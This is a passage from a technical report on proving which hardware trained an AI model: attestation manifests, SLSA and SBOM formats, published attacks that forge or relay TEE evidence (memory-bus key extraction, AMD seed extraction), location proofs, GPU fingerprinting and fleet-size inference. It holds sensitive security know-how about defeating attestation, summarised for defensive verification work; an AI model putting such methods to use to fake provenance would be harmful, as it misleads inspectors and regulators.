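          "name": "attestation-verifier",
          "uri": "tag:verifier.example,2026:service"
        },
        {
          "name": "verifier-policy",
          "digest": { "sha256": "ab12..." }
        }
      ],

      // Two entries for the driver because it changed on day 20
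      "version": {
        "controller": "4.2.1",
        "gpu-driver-from-day-1": "A.1",
        "gpu-driver-from-day-20": "A.2"
      }
    },

    "metadata": {
      // The same ID appears in the manifest and the logs
      "invocationId": "run-31-5e0c7a1e",
      "startedOn": "2026-03-02T00:00:00Z",
      "finishedOn": "2026-04-25T00:00:00Z",

      // Extension: lowest number of active nodes that had passed
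      "modeldev_minAttestedNodes": 2048
    },

    // Files that let a reader check the hardware claims
    "byproducts": [
      {
        "name": "device-manifest",
        "digest": { "sha256": "91c4..." },
        "annotations": {
          "distinctNodes": 2113,
          "distinctGpus": 16924
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "attestation-results",
        "digest": { "sha256": "d2f8..." }
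      },
      {
        "name": "attestation-evidence",
        "digest": { "sha256": "5b07..." }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The metadata has only one start time and one finish time, so the manifest has to record the restarts in between. The developer lists an outside verifier service with a URI but no digest, because they cannot hash software that runs on someone else's servers.

The two totals in the annotations are optional. An auditor can use them to notice a truncated manifest, but every reader can also see how much hardware the run used.

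### The draft Build Environment track

SLSA's build levels assume that readers fully trust the machines behind a build. A separate draft would require evidence about them. SLSA's *Build Environment track* has these levels above zero:

- Level 1 requires signed provenance for the VM or container image in which the build runs.
- Level 2 requires the host's software to measure the environment as it starts, and the build platform to compare the measurements with expected values.
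- Level 3 requires trusted hardware to sign the measurements, which in practice means a confidential VM.

The track is not part of version 1.2. SLSA's *Current activities* describes it as a draft whose requirements may change significantly, so the example developer should not claim any of its levels yet.

The example run would not clearly meet level 3 anyway, because that level covers the start-up of both the hypervisor and the VM, and a confidential VM's own report does not measure the hypervisor. The developer would need extra evidence from each host, perhaps from a TPM, a security chip that records what a server loads at start-up. The draft also requires a hosted build platform. A company's internal build service can count as one, but training jobs that run directly on servers without such a platform could not qualify until a later version.

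More importantly, the draft describes a build that runs in one environment, but the example run uses 2,048 VMs at a time and replaces some of them during the run. The draft's section on distributed builds contains only "TODO". The draft also does not mention GPUs, and it leaves physical attacks out of scope.

One requirement is still worth copying now. From level 2, software inside the environment must sign a statement linking the start-up measurements to the build's ID, and SLSA suggests SCAI as a format. The example developer could get a similar result by including the run's invocationId in the hash that each node's processor signs, so that the evidence shows which run the node was joining. Without the ID, a reader has to rely on the controller's log to rule out evidence from another job.

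A proposed revision of SLSA's *Build Environment track* would also require platforms at level 3 to include the results of these checks in the build provenance. It does not specify a field for them, but the attestation-results entry in byproducts would be a reasonable place in the example.

### Hardware in CycloneDX and SPDX

Some customers may already expect a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Xygeni lists both as predicate types for in-toto statements, so a developer can attach either to the same checkpoint.

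CycloneDX has component types for devices and firmware. Version 1.5 added a section on how a product was made. Workflows in that section can include a "runtime topology", a graph of which components depend on which. The graph could show that eight GPUs belong to node 17, but it is less suited to describing the speed or type of the links between nodes.

SPDX 3.0 has a build profile with fields for parameters and the environment, much like the older SLSA format. The SPDX "hasHost" relationship can link a build to the machine it ran on. A developer could create one for each node, but SPDX would not by itself record which training steps that node completed.

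In both formats, as in internalParameters, a device entry is a claim by whoever signs the document. A developer that publishes a bill of materials could list the GPU model there and refer to the manifest by digest. If the developer kept a second full device list, it would have to update both whenever someone found an error, and readers could not easily tell which was right if the lists differed.

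## Ways a valid device identity can mislead

Suppose an auditor checks the whole evidence archive for the example run and finds that every certificate leads back to the chip's manufacturer, every nonce matches, and no key is on a revocation list. The record could still be wrong about which machines trained the model, because a valid signature shows only that someone used a particular key.

### Four claims in one device entry

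An entry for a GPU in the device manifest combines four claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can be false although every signature is valid |
|---|---|---|
| The device is genuine | Certificate chain, fresh signature and revocation check | Someone has copied the signing key |
| It was in this node | Processor report that covers the GPU reports, measured VM software, topology check | The reports came from another machine |
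| It took part in this run | Node key, run ID in the signed hash, membership log | Another machine joined the job with a stolen node key |
| Its work went into this checkpoint | Step log and checkpoint digests signed by measured software | The developer discarded the node's steps or brought in weights from elsewhere |

A valid certificate chain and fresh evidence support only the claim that the device is genuine, and only while its key stays secret. A GPU's reports cover its identity, firmware and connections, but not the work it did.

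For the other three claims, a reader relies mainly on the measured software inside the confidential VM. Anyone who obtains the processor's signing key can undermine all three by signing a report that names the approved software while different software is running.

The claim about the checkpoint can fail even if no key has leaked. Suppose the example developer trains a model for months on unlisted machines, copies the weights to the attested cluster and trains for another 54 days. Every GPU in the manifest is genuine and contributed to the final checkpoint, but the record omits most of the training. To rule this out, the chain of checkpoint hashes has to reach back to the initial random weights, and the measured software has to reject weights from outside.

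### Evidence relayed from another machine

A nonce shows that a signature is recent but not where the signing machine is. A server that receives a nonce can forward it to a second server and return that server's answer. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a "mix-and-match" version of this attack, in which an attacker combines valid evidence from several machines so that it appears to come from one. A developer could relay attestation requests to a small, lawful cluster while the real training runs elsewhere.

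Ordinary attestation has no field that would expose this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example from Google Cloud. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area such as a confidential VM.) Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs start from, so anyone can start the same firmware on a private Intel server. The resulting evidence looks just like evidence from Google's data centre because neither contains a Google signature.

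Identical software makes substitution easier. All 2,048 VMs in the example have the same launch measurement, so a reader who checks only the measurement would not notice if a connection went to a different node. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a diversion attack and also describes a relay, in which an attacker copies values from a genuine machine's encrypted connection into its own. Protocols that tie the evidence only to a nonce are weak against this relay, while those that tie it to the server's certificate resist it unless a private key leaks. The manifest's node key offers similar protection, since each VM has its own key and the processor signs a hash that covers it.

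An attacker can also substitute GPU evidence from another machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail* against dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in confidential VMs. They used a stolen Intel key to sign false evidence for a VM, and presented as their own a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, whose GPU was doing none of the work. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running without hardware protection.

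Including a hash of the GPU reports in the processor's report, as recommended for the example nodes, prevents this kind of mismatch as long as the processor's key is safe. It would not have stopped Chuang and colleagues, because whoever holds the key can sign any hash.

### Keys taken through the memory bus

Current server processors encrypt the memory of confidential VMs deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. Someone who can watch the traffic between the processor and its memory can match repeated values and work out some of the data.

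Chuang and colleagues did this with a device placed between a memory module and its slot. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier literature had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They attacked a fully patched 5th-generation Intel Xeon server that had the best status in Intel's verification, "UpToDate". They recovered its Provisioning Certification Key, on which trust in all the server's TDX evidence depends, and could then sign TDX reports with any content on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time for the attack at about 15 minutes.

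The result for AMD was narrower. On a Zen 5 server, the researchers extracted signing keys in use inside a confidential VM, but they did not report extracting the key AMD processors use to sign attestation reports. This would still affect a training record, because the node key is also a signing key in VM memory. An attacker who copied node 17's key could let another machine join the job as node 17, even though the AMD report for the real node 17 would be genuine.

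Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats Intel's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption with a microcode update. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations.

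A real fix would require new hardware, so the weakness will probably last as long as operators keep their current servers. Sakurai points out that an earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

### AMD's root seed

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys using only software, without physical access to the server. They attacked the EPYC 7413, from AMD's "Milan" generation, the first to support SEV-SNP.

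AMD designed its versioned key, the VCEK, to limit the damage from old, flawed firmware. Each processor's permanent boot code repeatedly hashes its root seed and gives the result to the firmware, using fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, version 9 gets the seed after 246 hashes and version 8 gets it after 247. Version 9 can calculate version 8's value with one more hash, but version 8 cannot reverse the hash to get version 9's, so an attacker who breaks version 8 can't pretend to run version 9. This protection fails if anyone outside the boot code learns the root seed, because they can then calculate the value for every version.

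Shen and Qin combined two weaknesses. A flaw in the permanent boot code let them run their own firmware on the processor's security chip. They then found that they could recover the seed because AMD had protected the fuses containing it against reading but not against writing. The attacker needs no special equipment, but does need full administrative control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, which a remote management controller can provide. Shen and Qin have published their code, so repeating the attack could take little money or effort.

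AMD published a security brief about the boot-code flaw in May 2026. It recommends securing the flash memory that contains the firmware, which helps an honest owner but not an outsider who suspects the owner. AMD responded to the seed extraction by saying that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack relies on exploiting the boot-code flaw, which requires a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed.

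That reply does not resolve the problem for provenance. AMD had dealt with the older vulnerability through a firmware update, and a reader could check the attestation report for the updated version. But an attacker can load the old firmware, extract the seed, and sign reports that list the new version. AMD cannot rewrite the boot code in chips it has already sold.

Physical extraction from the same generation was already possible. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) described an attack that disturbed the processor's power supply and concluded that the attack broke SEV attestation on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server processors. Shen and Qin removed the need to open the machine. Their demonstration covers only Milan, so it isn't evidence that later AMD generations have the same flaws.

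A cloud provider's shared AMD key, the VLEK, is no safer on these processors. Shen and Qin explain that the provider delivers it through a channel protected by the VCEK, so it has the same weakness.

### Records signed before the disclosure

A signature remains mathematically valid after its key leaks, so software that checks an old record will still accept it. The reader has to determine whether the device or someone with a copy of its key signed the record.

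Dates help only if they come from someone other than the developer. Someone who extracts a Milan root seed today can calculate the keys for older firmware and fabricate a report that appears to be from last year. If an independent verifier chose the nonce and signed a dated result at the time, the reader knows that the evidence existed then. An archive of raw reports with nonces chosen by the developer does not show this. Even an early date is not conclusive, because the weaknesses were in the hardware before anyone published them.

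How much of the example record would survive depends on its processors:

- **Intel, 4th generation or later:** The evidence is still useful if nobody untrusted had physical access to the servers. Requiring recent firmware doesn't separate sound records from doubtful ones, since the attack worked on a fully updated machine.
- **AMD Milan:** The firmware version in a report is no longer convincing by itself. If the developer administered the servers, the reader should treat the reports as the developer's own claims.
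- **AMD Zen 5:** The processor reports keep their value against the attack that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated, but the node keys are doubtful if someone untrusted could reach the memory modules.

None of these attacks extracted a GPU's own key, so the example's GPU evidence would still support the claim that 16,924 genuine GPUs signed reports (eight in each of the 2,113 servers, plus 20 replacements). But the reader could no longer be sure that those GPUs were in the listed nodes or ran the listed software.

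If each server has its own identifier, an outsider who has stolen one key could forge any number of reports, but they would all appear to come from the same server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to one processor or platform. A developer with a whole fleet is less constrained, because it could extract a key from every server. At 15 minutes per server, one person with one device would need 512 hours, or about three weeks of continuous work, to do this for 2,048 Intel servers, not counting the time to open each machine and install the device. That is a modest obstacle for a company that can afford the cluster.

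### Proving where a server is

Because the memory-bus attacks require physical access, several proposals try to show that a server is somewhere an attacker could not reach it. Chuang and colleagues report that users of confidential VMs began moving towards such checks after the disclosure.

#### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues propose a design called Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds a second signer to the processor's evidence. The signer is the server's TPM security chip. The cloud provider certifies each TPM in its data centres. In the stronger version, where a customer rents a whole physical server, the check works as follows:

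1. The TPM measures the host's start-up software, including the hypervisor and a program called a virtual TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only if the host started the approved software. The physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own processor-signed report.
4. The verifier checks both sets of evidence, confirms that the hash matches, and compares the software measurements.

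If the host relays a TPM signature from a server in another building, the hash in the VM's report does not match. Software measurements alone would not reveal the relay, because servers with the same software have the same measurements. The provider's certificate for the individual TPM identifies the physical machine.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and report a total overhead of roughly 0.6 seconds per check, made up of about 0.3 seconds for the virtual TPM's signature, 0.05 for TDX attestation and 0.2 for the comparison. With their slower measurements of 0.55 seconds for a physical TPM and 1.1 for TDX on a local server, the total would be about 1.85 seconds. Either overhead is small relative to the example run. If all the nodes worked in parallel, checking them after each of 466 interruptions would add between 5 and 15 minutes over 54 days.

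In a training cluster, the design would suit only the Intel version of the example, because it relies on measurements of software loaded after start-up, which AMD's SEV-SNP did not provide. It also covers the VM and its host but not the GPUs, so the developer would still need to connect the GPU reports to the VM.

Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that the VM and TPM evidence come from the same machine, assuming, among other things, that the data centre does not tamper with its own hardware. They argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

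#### Ownership endorsements

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is simpler. The owner collects the platform instance ID from each server and signs a certificate that contains it. A verifier then checks whether the ID in the server's evidence matches a certificate from an owner it trusts.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a factory reset gives the server a new ID and invalidates the old endorsement. An owner who suspects that someone has copied a server's key can therefore reset the server and endorse it again, and evidence forged under the old ID will no longer match. The essay says Intel had not yet released the tools for this, but Sakurai's September 2026 paper says Intel now ships the feature with its attestation software. The feature works only with Intel processors.

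An ownership certificate doesn't show what software the host is running. Rezabek and colleagues note that a dishonest provider could attack the VM through a modified hypervisor running on properly endorsed hardware. They suggest using endorsements to identify the fleet and their own design to check each host.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation signs an X.509 certificate (the standard format for website certificates) for each processor identifier. The verifier performs normal attestation, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. If the organisation sells a server or suspects a compromise, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

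In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds with TDX. Issuing a certificate took at most 7.1 milliseconds, so issuing them for all 2,113 servers in the example would take about 15 seconds of computing. The Arm results came from an emulator because no production hardware was available. A cloud provider that hides AMD chip IDs would make the comparison impossible. The threat model excludes anyone with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

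#### Registries of hosts

A cloud provider can also publish a list of the PPIDs of its Intel servers. A reader can then look up the PPID found in the evidence, and a server in someone's basement should not be on the list. The Ritual employee's essay reported that Google was working on a PPID-based link but did not describe a finished service. Like an ownership certificate, such a list is the provider's statement about its own machines.

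In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project from the paper by Rezabek and colleagues, several independent organisations jointly maintain a signed, append-only registry that links chip identifiers to verified physical locations. According to Sakurai, the evidence for registration includes visits by members, tamper-evident radio tags and Data Center Execution Assurance. A majority of members must approve each addition.

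Sakurai, whose own system is an alternative, criticises the registry's cost and its dependence on a central database. The registry would be expensive for the example cluster if members had to inspect 2,048 servers and then each of the 65 replacements. But the inspections give others a reason to believe the owner's claims. Without them, the registry would only record those claims, as a certificate that takes seven milliseconds to issue does.

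### Identifying a GPU by its memory timing

The location proposals all identify the server's main processor. Another line of research tries to recognise the GPU itself without using a manufacturer's key.

A GPU contains many small processing units, and the time each one takes to read from memory depends partly on where it sits on the chip. Tiny manufacturing differences may also affect the pattern of delays. In the June 2026 preprint *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay measured these delays with a program any cloud tenant can run. Their software summarises the measurements and hashes them together with the program's code and settings, producing a certificate that a verifier can check without a GPU.

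The test used five rented GPUs. An RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours, and its pattern of delays barely changed. Each processing unit's delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, compared with an average delay of about 350 cycles. A classifier distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. Those are different products with different numbers of processing units, so the result does not show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model, as a cluster of H100s would require.

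Other studies provide some evidence that GPUs of the same model can be told apart. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two L40s whose average delays differed by only 0.28 cycles, and a classifier identified them every time from their detailed delay patterns. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) covered 24 H200s in 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Fingerprints from the same GPU were generally closer to one another than to those from other GPUs, but they occasionally varied a lot.

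A set of 24 GPUs has 276 pairs. The 16,384 GPUs in the example have about 134 million, so an error too rare to appear in the H200 study could still cause many false matches in the cluster. For now, the method is better suited to checking one GPU against its own earlier fingerprint than to searching a whole fleet.

Alpay and Alpay also used timing to check the hardware class. A V100, an H200 and a B200 each showed a different memory layout, so the method could expose a provider that charged for one generation and supplied another. The three tests do not show whether the method can distinguish an H100 from an H20, which share a chip design.

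To check the machine's location, they measured how quickly it answered computers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it covers about 158 kilometres in a 0.79-millisecond round trip, and the machine can be at most 79 kilometres away. With 168 usable measurements, they placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. Results were much coarser with 30 reference points, and the timing for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia was also consistent with Reykjavik.

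The certificate is weak evidence against a dishonest operator. No hardware key signs the timings, so the hash can show that the data hasn't changed since it was hashed, but it can't show that a particular GPU produced it. An operator in full control of the machine could submit measurements recorded earlier. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the method isn't tamper-proof and regard the manufacturer's attestation as stronger where available.

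### When the developer owns the servers

Confidential computing assumes that whoever hosts a server will not attack it physically, but many large developers host their own. A company that claims to have trained a model on certain machines can then open those machines, attach equipment and replace firmware. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, although these are the attacks that a treaty inspector or export-control officer would worry about.

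The argument from reputation is also weaker. A cloud provider has little to gain from falsifying one tenant's evidence, but a developer hiding a forbidden training run may gain a lot. The same applies to a cloud company that trains its own models in its own data centres.

The proposals therefore differ in value according to who runs the servers:

| Proposal | Developer rents from an independent cloud | Developer owns and runs the servers |
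|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Strong evidence of location on supported Intel servers | Useful only if an outside body certifies the TPMs and controls access |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The cloud confirms that the server is its own | Confirms ownership, which nobody disputed |
| Provider's list of PPIDs | Quick check that a server belongs to the cloud | The developer's own inventory |
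| Proof of Cloud registry | Outside confirmation of location | Useful if members inspect the servers and their seals stay intact |
| TEE Anchor | The cloud vouches for Intel or AMD servers | Useful only if an outside organisation issues the certificates and controls access |
| Memory-timing fingerprint | May reveal that the provider swapped a GPU | May help an inspector who runs the test on site |

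A developer with its own servers could put them in a building run by another company, which would control the doors and log every visit. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for company premises, in which a trusted authority certifies the hardware and relies on tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. The authority would have to start with uncompromised machines, because a key copied before the servers arrived would still work afterwards. On Intel servers, it could supervise a factory reset before signing the new platform IDs.

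Guards and seals would not protect Milan servers from the software attack, because the developer would still administer them remotely. An inspector who distrusts the developer should not rely on evidence from that generation at all.

The example developer can make its record easier to judge by stating who had physical access to the servers, who administered them, and whether those parties were independent of the developer. SLSA has no field for this, but the documentation behind builder.id can hold it. If access changed during the 54 days, the manifest should give the dates, because a week in the developer's own workshop changes how much a reader can trust every report the server signed afterwards.

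## What the record reveals about a developer's fleet

The details that make the example record hard to fake also describe the developer's hardware. A reader who can confirm that node 17 contained eight particular GPUs can look for the same GPUs in every other record the developer publishes. The ability to tell that two records involve the same device, fleet or operator is called linkability. How much linkability matters depends on who reads the records.

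### What each reader learns

The table assumes that each reader has the full manifest and evidence archive, except the chip maker's verification service, which has only the evidence it receives for checking.

| Reader | Device identifiers | Host identifiers | Counts and dates | Versions | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether two models used the same GPUs | Possibly which cloud hosted the run | Approximate compute and cost | How current the software was | Little without expert help |
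| Competitor | Fleet size, and how projects share it | The developer's supplier | Spending, and when the cluster becomes free | How quickly the developer updates | Network design and placement choices |
| Cloud provider | Which model a tenant trained on which GPUs | Nothing new | Little beyond its own billing data | Software that the tenant ran inside its VMs | How the tenant divided the work |
| Chip maker's service | Which GPUs work together | Nothing from GPU evidence alone | Number of GPUs and restarts | Driver and firmware versions | Which GPUs share switches, if the evidence includes it |
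| Regulator | Whether each GPU is in an official register | Who owns the servers | Whether the run passed a threshold | Whether known flaws weaken the evidence | Whether the nodes could work as one cluster |
| Attacker | Which machines recur in important runs | Which provider to target | How valuable the target is | Which known flaws to try | Which switches many nodes depend on |

The developer should assume that competitors and attackers will read anything in a public manifest, even though most people who download the checkpoint will never open it.

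Host identifiers can reveal a business relationship. Google now runs a public registry of the PPIDs of its Intel hosts. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation that has added the lookup to its verification software, one web request shows whether a server belongs to Google. Anyone with the evidence can therefore find out whether the developer rents from Google, even if the contract is confidential.

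A competitor can calculate the cluster's failure rate from the restarts and replacement nodes recorded in the same file. It can also calculate the training speed, which is a measure of how well the training software works. The sample entry for node 17, for example, covers 3,480 steps in 5 hours and 43 minutes, or about 5.9 seconds per step.

A cloud provider knows which servers a tenant rented and for how long, but it may not know what the tenant did with them, since confidential VMs are meant to hide that. The manifest connects those servers to a particular checkpoint, which is a problem if the provider also trains its own models and competes with the tenant.

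For a regulator, linkability is often the reason to ask for identifiers. If two developers list the same GPU for the same hours, at least one record is wrong, and only someone with both lists would notice. But the regulator then holds inventories from several competing companies, and one leak could expose them all.

### Estimating the fleet from two published runs

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, works on GPUs because their permanent identifiers serve as marks.

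Suppose the developer publishes records of two runs, A and B. Each lists 16,384 GPUs (ignoring replacements, to keep the numbers simple), and 8,192 GPUs appear in both lists. Half of run B's GPUs had therefore been in run A. If the scheduler picked run B's GPUs at random from the fleet, run A's GPUs should make up about half of the whole fleet too:

```
shared / run B   = run A / fleet
8,192 / 16,384   = 16,384 / fleet
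fleet            = 16,384² / 8,192 = 32,768
```

Together, the lists contain 24,576 different GPUs, so the developer has used at least that many. This minimum does not depend on how the scheduler works.

If the assignment were random, the estimate would be precise. Schedulers assign whole nodes, so the calculation uses 2,048 nodes in each run, with 1,024 shared between them. Chance would typically change the number of shared nodes by no more than about 32 in either direction, which puts the fleet between roughly 31,800 and 33,800 GPUs, so any large error would have to come from the assumptions.

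*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four conditions for capture-recapture estimates. The population must not change between samples, nobody may lose or misread the marks, the samples must be independent, and every member of the population must have the same chance of appearing in a sample.

The marks are fairly reliable as long as the reader compares ueids rather than attestation keys, which can change with the firmware. Even if the fleet has grown, the formula gives its size at the time of run B, provided the scheduler mixes new GPUs evenly with old ones.

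The other two assumptions usually fail. A scheduler tries to place a job's nodes close together on the network. The same large cluster may run one training job after another, while GPUs that serve customers run none. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains that unequal chances of selection create positive dependence between lists, so a member of one list is more likely to be on the other. This makes the estimate too low, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of research that uses French health records. Negative dependence makes the estimate too high.

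If the developer has 100,000 GPUs but trains models only in a building with 32,768 of them, the estimate is still 32,768, about a third of the fleet.

The formula can also overestimate the fleet. Suppose the fleet has only 24,576 GPUs, and after run A half of its GPUs go to fine-tuning the finished model. Run B gets the other half, plus the 8,192 GPUs that run A never used. The two lists again share 8,192 GPUs, so the estimate of 32,768 is a third too high. If the two runs happen at the same time, they share no GPUs and the formula divides by zero.

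For a developer with several sites, an underestimate seems more likely, because large jobs keep returning to the few clusters that can run them.

The French review recommends at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other. With a third run, an outsider could compare the estimates from each pair, and a wide spread would suggest that the assignment was not random. Close agreement would be weaker evidence, because if all three runs took place in the same building, the estimates could agree and still miss every GPU elsewhere.

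If the runs belong to two developers that rent from the same cloud, the formula estimates the size of the cloud's pool of rental GPUs, not either developer's share of it.

### Numbers issued in sequence

A single list would reveal more if the serial numbers were sequential. In the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated Germany's monthly tank production from the serial numbers on a few tanks. If the numbers start at 1, and the highest in a random sample of k items is m, a good estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. The m/k term allows for the likely gap between m and the highest number in existence.

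If a chip maker numbered its GPUs this way, a published list would reveal more about the maker's output than about the developer's fleet. Blocks of consecutive numbers might still show which GPUs the developer bought together. NVIDIA does not explain how it computes its ueids, so a developer can't rule out such a pattern.

The developer's own labels are a more likely leak. The manifest calls one node n0017, which suggests that the operator numbers its nodes in order. Suppose an engineer's conference talk names ten nodes, the highest of which is n3600. The formula gives 3,600 + 360 − 1 = 3,959 nodes, or about 31,700 GPUs. The full manifest has 2,113 labels. In a fleet of 4,096 nodes, the average gap between labels would be about two, so the highest label would almost equal the number of nodes.

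### What counts, dates and versions reveal without identifiers

Even with every identifier removed, the GPU model, the number of nodes and the dates are enough to estimate the computation, as in the earlier calculation of about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. They also allow a rough estimate of the cost, which is between $42 million and $64 million for 21.2 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour.

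Dates from several records can set a minimum size for the fleet. If two anonymous records each show 2,048 active eight-GPU nodes in the same week, the developer used at least 32,768 GPUs that week. This minimum is more reliable than the Lincoln–Petersen estimate because it doesn't depend on how the scheduler chose the nodes.

Software versions matter most to an attacker. Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing a device runs a vulnerable firmware version helps an attacker target it. *RATS Privacy Framework*, a set of slides by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann for an IETF meeting, gives an example in which an attacker asks a security module for its firmware version and learns that the module has every flaw published since 2019. After breaking in, the attacker asks again and sees from the garbled reply that the attack has worked.

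The example manifest lists firmware versions for the GPUs, switches and processors, and anyone can compare them with the manufacturers' security bulletins. A record published six months after the run may list firmware that the developer has since replaced. But a flaw in the silicon lasts as long as the server, so the processor's generation remains useful to an attacker. The dates of past upgrades also show how long the developer usually takes to install a patch, which helps an attacker estimate how long the next flaw will remain exploitable.

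Leaving the firmware version out of the record may not hide it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes infer a claim's value by knowing which values the relying party accepts. If a verifier's published policy requires a minimum firmware version, a passing result shows that the node had that version or a later one.

They recommend keeping such policies confidential, along with reference values and endorsements, because these could show an attacker how the defences work. That advice is hard to follow in a provenance record, since outsiders cannot interpret "attested node" unless they know what the verifier required.

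### What the attestation standards say about privacy

In its Entity Attestation Token standard, the IETF warns that a UEID is "usually not privacy-preserving", because anyone who receives several tokens from one device can link them. It expects many tokens to omit the UEID for this reason. It also describes other options, such as deriving a different UEID for each recipient.

Two less obvious claims, the bootseed and the nonce, can cause the same problem. The bootseed stays the same until a machine restarts, so it links all the tokens from one boot. A nonce can reveal information if someone bases it on a meaningful value, such as an account name. If a developer put a project's code name into its nonces, the verifier and everyone who later received the evidence would learn the name.

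The main concern in both this standard and the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues is the privacy of people who own or use devices. Birkholz and colleagues make each device responsible for sending evidence only to verifiers it trusts, and suggest that a device can first request the verifier's own attestation.

Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, argue that this does not go far enough. They say the architecture only briefly considers that a verifier or relying party might use attestation to extract information against the device owner's interests. Their analysis covers organisations as well as individuals, so it fits a developer's fleet better than the older texts do.

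Disclosures to verifiers, relying parties and eavesdroppers each need a different control. Encrypting the evidence stops an eavesdropper from reading it but doesn't reduce what the verifier learns. A verifier usually needs detailed evidence, whereas a relying party can often manage with a short result. A developer that publishes its raw evidence archive gives every relying party the access that only the verifier needs.

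Ounsworth and Tschofenig also warn about fingerprints, which are combinations of details that together identify a machine even though no single detail is unique. The nodes in the example cluster are nearly identical, so a fingerprint would rarely distinguish one node from another, but it could easily identify the cluster. If two anonymous records both list 2,048 nodes, controller version 4.2.1 and the same placement rule, they probably come from the same developer.

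A software digest can have the same effect. When users customise software, its hash quickly becomes unique, according to Ounsworth and Tschofenig. If the developer built its own VM image, other companies' VMs probably don't have the same launch measurement. Anyone who finds that measurement in another record can connect the record to the developer.

The framework is still an early draft, submitted to an IETF working group for adoption. The May version expires on 23 November 2026.

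### What the verification service collects

Linkage begins before the developer publishes anything. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity and identifying certificates. NVIDIA says it uses this data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs it for those purposes, but its privacy notice sets no fixed retention period.

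If the example developer attested every node after each of 466 interruptions, NVIDIA would receive about 7.6 million GPU reports in 54 days. It could use the GPU identities and request times to work out when the run started, how often it stopped and which GPUs disappeared from it. If the developer attested its whole fleet, NVIDIA could count the GPUs.

NVIDIA may already know roughly how many GPUs a large customer has bought, although many GPUs reach their users through server makers and cloud companies. Attestation also shows the company which GPUs work together, when, and which network their requests come from. It does not by itself reveal which model the GPUs are training.

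Using Intel's service adds Intel as another recipient. NVIDIA would then probably see Intel's IP address instead of the developer's, but would still receive the GPU certificates.

Checking the evidence on the developer's own servers reduces the disclosure but may not eliminate it. A local verifier still queries NVIDIA's status service for revoked certificates, and such a query normally identifies a certificate by its serial number. A developer that wants to hide its cluster size from its supplier should therefore check which requests the local verifier sends.

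### What developers disclose in practice

Public accounts of training runs usually describe hardware classes and sometimes counts, but not individual devices. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 was unusually open, giving the GPU model, the approximate number of GPUs and the causes of interruptions. It also described the network in detail, with 16 GPUs in each rack, 192 racks in a pod and eight pods in a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the hardware, training compute and model size, citing competition and safety.

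More recent practice is closer to OpenAI's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the least disclosed topics. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and assessed some companies for the first time.

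AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of them in 2025. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, shows that a commercial developer can disclose extensively. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

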